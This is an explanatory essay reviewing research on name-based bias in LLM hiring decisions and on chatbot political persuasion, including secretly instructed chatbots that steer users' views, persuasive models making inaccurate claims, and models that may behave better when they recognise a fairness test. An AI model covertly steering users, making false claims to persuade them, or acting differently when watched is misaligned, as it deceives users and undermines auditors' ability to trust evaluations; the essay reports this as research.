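GPT-4 is out of date, and newer models behave differently. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to give applicants a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in name. The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points found at 108 large American companies in an earlier experiment with real job applications. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points,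 and four had no significant gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training first overcorrected for the prejudice in the training text and then improved, which would mean that developers' deliberate correction caused a new, unintended bias.

These averages understate how much a name can matter. The model with the 3-point gap, a small version of Llama 3.1, gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%). It must have chosen the black name in about 2,180 of those and the white name in about 1,460. Most of these differences cancel out in the average, but an applicant rejected because of her name still misses the interview.

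The most careful recent audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found almost no demographic bias in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Vohra and Ravikiran tested the models on hiring, lending and emergency-room triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between white names and others was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between black and white names was 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. They also planted artificial gaps to test their method, and it reliably detected the larger ones. Being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any difference in race or sex they measured.

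Models may behave better when they recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models identical applications under different names and asked what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But when the researchers mixed the names among applicants of varying quality, the models volunteered that explanation only 2% of the time, and there was still no significant gap.

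Names are also a weak signal of race, and an applicant's dialect or an explicit statement of race may affect the same model differently. According to *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), about a third of the time, an audit that uses only one such signal contradicts the conclusion from most of the others. Companies also don't always use the newest models. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) tested six models that people can run on their own computers, making them choose between two names to fill a blank in a sentence. The models preferred white names, though gender and age made more difference. Filling a blank is very different from rejecting a job applicant, but such a preference is a good reason to test a model before using it to screen anyone.

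### From fictional applicants to real ones

None of these studies followed a real job application, so they can't show how often an employer acts on a biased recommendation. The best-documented harm to real people comes from other kinds of software, such as the medical program that underestimated how ill black patients were.

A small gap can still affect many people. If employers used a model with GPT-3.5's bias to screen 100,000 black applicants, about 2,000 fewer of them would get a phone interview than if they had typically white names. But a model's bias should be compared with that of whoever would otherwise make the decision. An employer whose recruiters favour white applicants by 1.6 points would discriminate less if it replaced them with a model that had no gap.

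Software can also shut an applicant out of many employers at once, which one prejudiced recruiter can't do. Suppose she applies to 20 employers whose recruiters each have an even chance of rejecting her. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 reject her is about one in a million. If all 20 follow the same program, it is one in two. Derek Mobley makes roughly this complaint about his hundred-odd rejections. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Workday must face class-action claims on behalf of black and female applicants as well as older ones. That ruling doesn't establish that the software was biased.

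### How far a partisan chatbot moves people

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to imagine being mayors dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans. Each participant discussed a draft budget with one of three versions of GPT-3.5: one with hidden instructions to be liberal, one with hidden instructions to be conservative, and one with neither. Democrats who got the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who got the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. Participants who noticed the bias were no better at resisting it, though those who said they knew more about AI were swayed slightly less.

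The budget was imaginary, which may have made people easier to persuade. But much larger experiments also found that chatbots can change political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10.6 points for models told to concentrate on facts and evidence. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

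Many of the claims were wrong. Telling a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use plenty of information lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot using all the most persuasive methods at once would move people's opinions by about 16 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. Persuasion depended on the number of claims, true or false. Falsehood itself doesn't seem to persuade people, since telling a Llama model to make things up produced more false claims but no more persuasion.

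Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to shift. Before the 2024 election, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that a conversation raised support for the chatbot's candidate by two or three points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect lasted a month. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the average effect of a political advertisement. A deliberately partisan chatbot can also have an unintended bias. In this study and similar ones in Canada and Poland, the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told all of them to stick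 to the facts.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' had disappeared. Whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

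### Persuasion hidden in ordinary conversation

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged a conversation about politics. In Lin's, participants also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). A company that secretly slanted its chatbot would have to influence people who mostly came to ask about something else.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on 3,160 registered voters. They built a chatbot like ChatGPT and gave people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for those eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive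 conversation.

The secret persuasion moved people by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the participants had been voting on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the secret persuasion by one point, a change too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size.

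The chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw it come up, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. This scarcity is only part of the explanation, because even among people who received the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing mention gave them so little to think about. The targets of the secret persuasion also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

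This is the best evidence so far about hidden steering, and it is reassuring. But Velez and colleagues studied one policy for two months, and paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week with a chatbot they hadn't chosen. A person who picks a chatbot because it suits her may trust it more and use it for years. A mild slant on taxes, crime and immigration together would also come up far more often than basic income did. No experiment has measured the effect of such a broad slant over several years. Velez and colleagues think it would at least be easier for outside auditors to catch, because it would affect so many answers.

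### How many people ask about politics

Political questions are a small part of what people ask chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. A broader category that included public policy and social issues made up 5.75%. Claude's users may not be typical, but the share was also small on Velez and colleagues' own chatbot, where about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms.

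Even small shares can amount to many conversations. If 50 million Americans each had ten chatbot conversations a week, 0.51% would be about 2.5 million conversations about elections every week, and 0.01% would be 50,000 requests for voting advice.

Some of those people would get slanted advice. In *Measuring Partisan Bias and Issue Ownership in AI Models*, Zilinsky (2026) asked 12 models which party to vote for. When the user described herself as clearly liberal or conservative, the models recommended the party that matched her views. When she said she disagreed with both parties, they recommended the Democrats in 27.9% of answers and the Republicans in 15.1%. Models from xAI and DeepSeek tended to recommend the Republicans. The slant was therefore greatest for voters who hadn't made up their minds, though Zilinsky didn't test whether anyone would follow the advice.

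### The two harms side by side

Bias in decisions and slant in answers hurt people in such different ways that a single scale of harm wouldn't mean much. A point-by-point comparison, with unintended and deliberate slant in separate columns, is more useful.

| | Unintended bias in decisions | Unintended slant in answers | Deliberate hidden steering of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is hurt** | Applicants, borrowers and patients | Users, and the side that the slant disfavours | The same people, and customers who paid for something else |
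| **How many** | A few in every hundred people scored, in the worst recent name audits | Possibly most chatbot users, if most models lean the same way | One company's users, while the steering lasts |
| **How badly** | Some lose a job, a loan or medical care | Most change their opinions slightly, if at all | Usually the same, but bad advice can cost money or health |
| **Can they notice?** | Rarely, because they don't see other people's results | Sometimes, by comparing chatbots that differ | Quickly if it is crude, rarely if it is subtle |
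| **Is there a legal remedy?** | Yes for jobs, credit and housing, if they can prove an unjustified gap | Very little, unless the company claimed to be neutral | Yes, if regulators can prove that the company misled its customers |

A biased decision usually harms each person it affects much more than a slanted answer does, because an applicant may never get a second chance at the job. The law forbids unjustified disparate impact in hiring, but Salinas and colleagues point out that such rules apply only in certain areas, and that it is hard to say what "intent" would mean for an algorithm. The woman who gets a low offer for her bicycle would therefore probably have no case. She also isn't the chatbot's user, so a warning on the buyer's screen wouldn't help her.

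Warnings do help some users resist a slant. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that telling participants a chatbot was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. But this chatbot was arguing against misconceptions, so the warning also made people less receptive to accurate information.

### When nobody ordered the slant

A slanted answer has the same effect on a reader whether or not anyone at the company intended the slant. The experiments provide some evidence that unintended influence can be as large as deliberate influence. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people had spoken conversations with models, some of which took one side of an issue. A model with no instructions to persuade moved opinions by 0.37 points in one direction, and a model that argued the issue had gone "too far" moved them by 0.38 points in the other. But a model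 that argued it had gone "not far enough" moved them by 0.96 points, so deliberate persuasion could be much stronger.

In the study by Fisher and colleagues, the supposedly neutral chatbot also shifted people in both parties to the left on two obscure topics that liberals tend to support, and the liberal version had no further effect. The shift may have come from learning about the topics rather than from a slant in the chatbot. One topic was the Lacey Act, a law against wildlife trafficking, which people may reasonably decide they like once they learn what it does.

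A routine update can also change a model's influence. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o that apparently differed only in OpenAI's post-training. When both were instructed to persuade, the newer one shifted people's views 3.5 points further, and the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 points lower. There is no sign that OpenAI intended either change.

Unintended slant may also reach more people. Suppose 100 million people use chatbots, and a company that serves a tenth of them secretly changes the minds of one user in 100 on some policy. It has then changed 100,000 minds. If all the leading chatbots lean the same way by accident and change the minds of only one user in 500, they change 200,000. These numbers are invented, but most models seem to lean the same way. A shared slant is also harder to notice and may last for years. By contrast, xAI removed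 the February 2025 instruction that protected Musk and Trump after users pointed it out.

Deliberate steering has dangers of its own because a company can choose the issue and the moment, and try again if the first attempt fails. Velez and colleagues found that secret persuasion had about three times its average effect among people who had an opportunity for a conversation about basic income in the last day before the final survey. They warn that this comparison doesn't prove cause and effect, but it suggests that a chatbot steered on the eve of an election could have a larger effect than one with the same slant all year. Secret steering also deceives people, which is wrong even if it doesn't change their minds.

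These are good reasons for a rule against deliberate steering. But a rule based on intent alone would not have covered GPT-3.5's preference for white applicants, which presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted.
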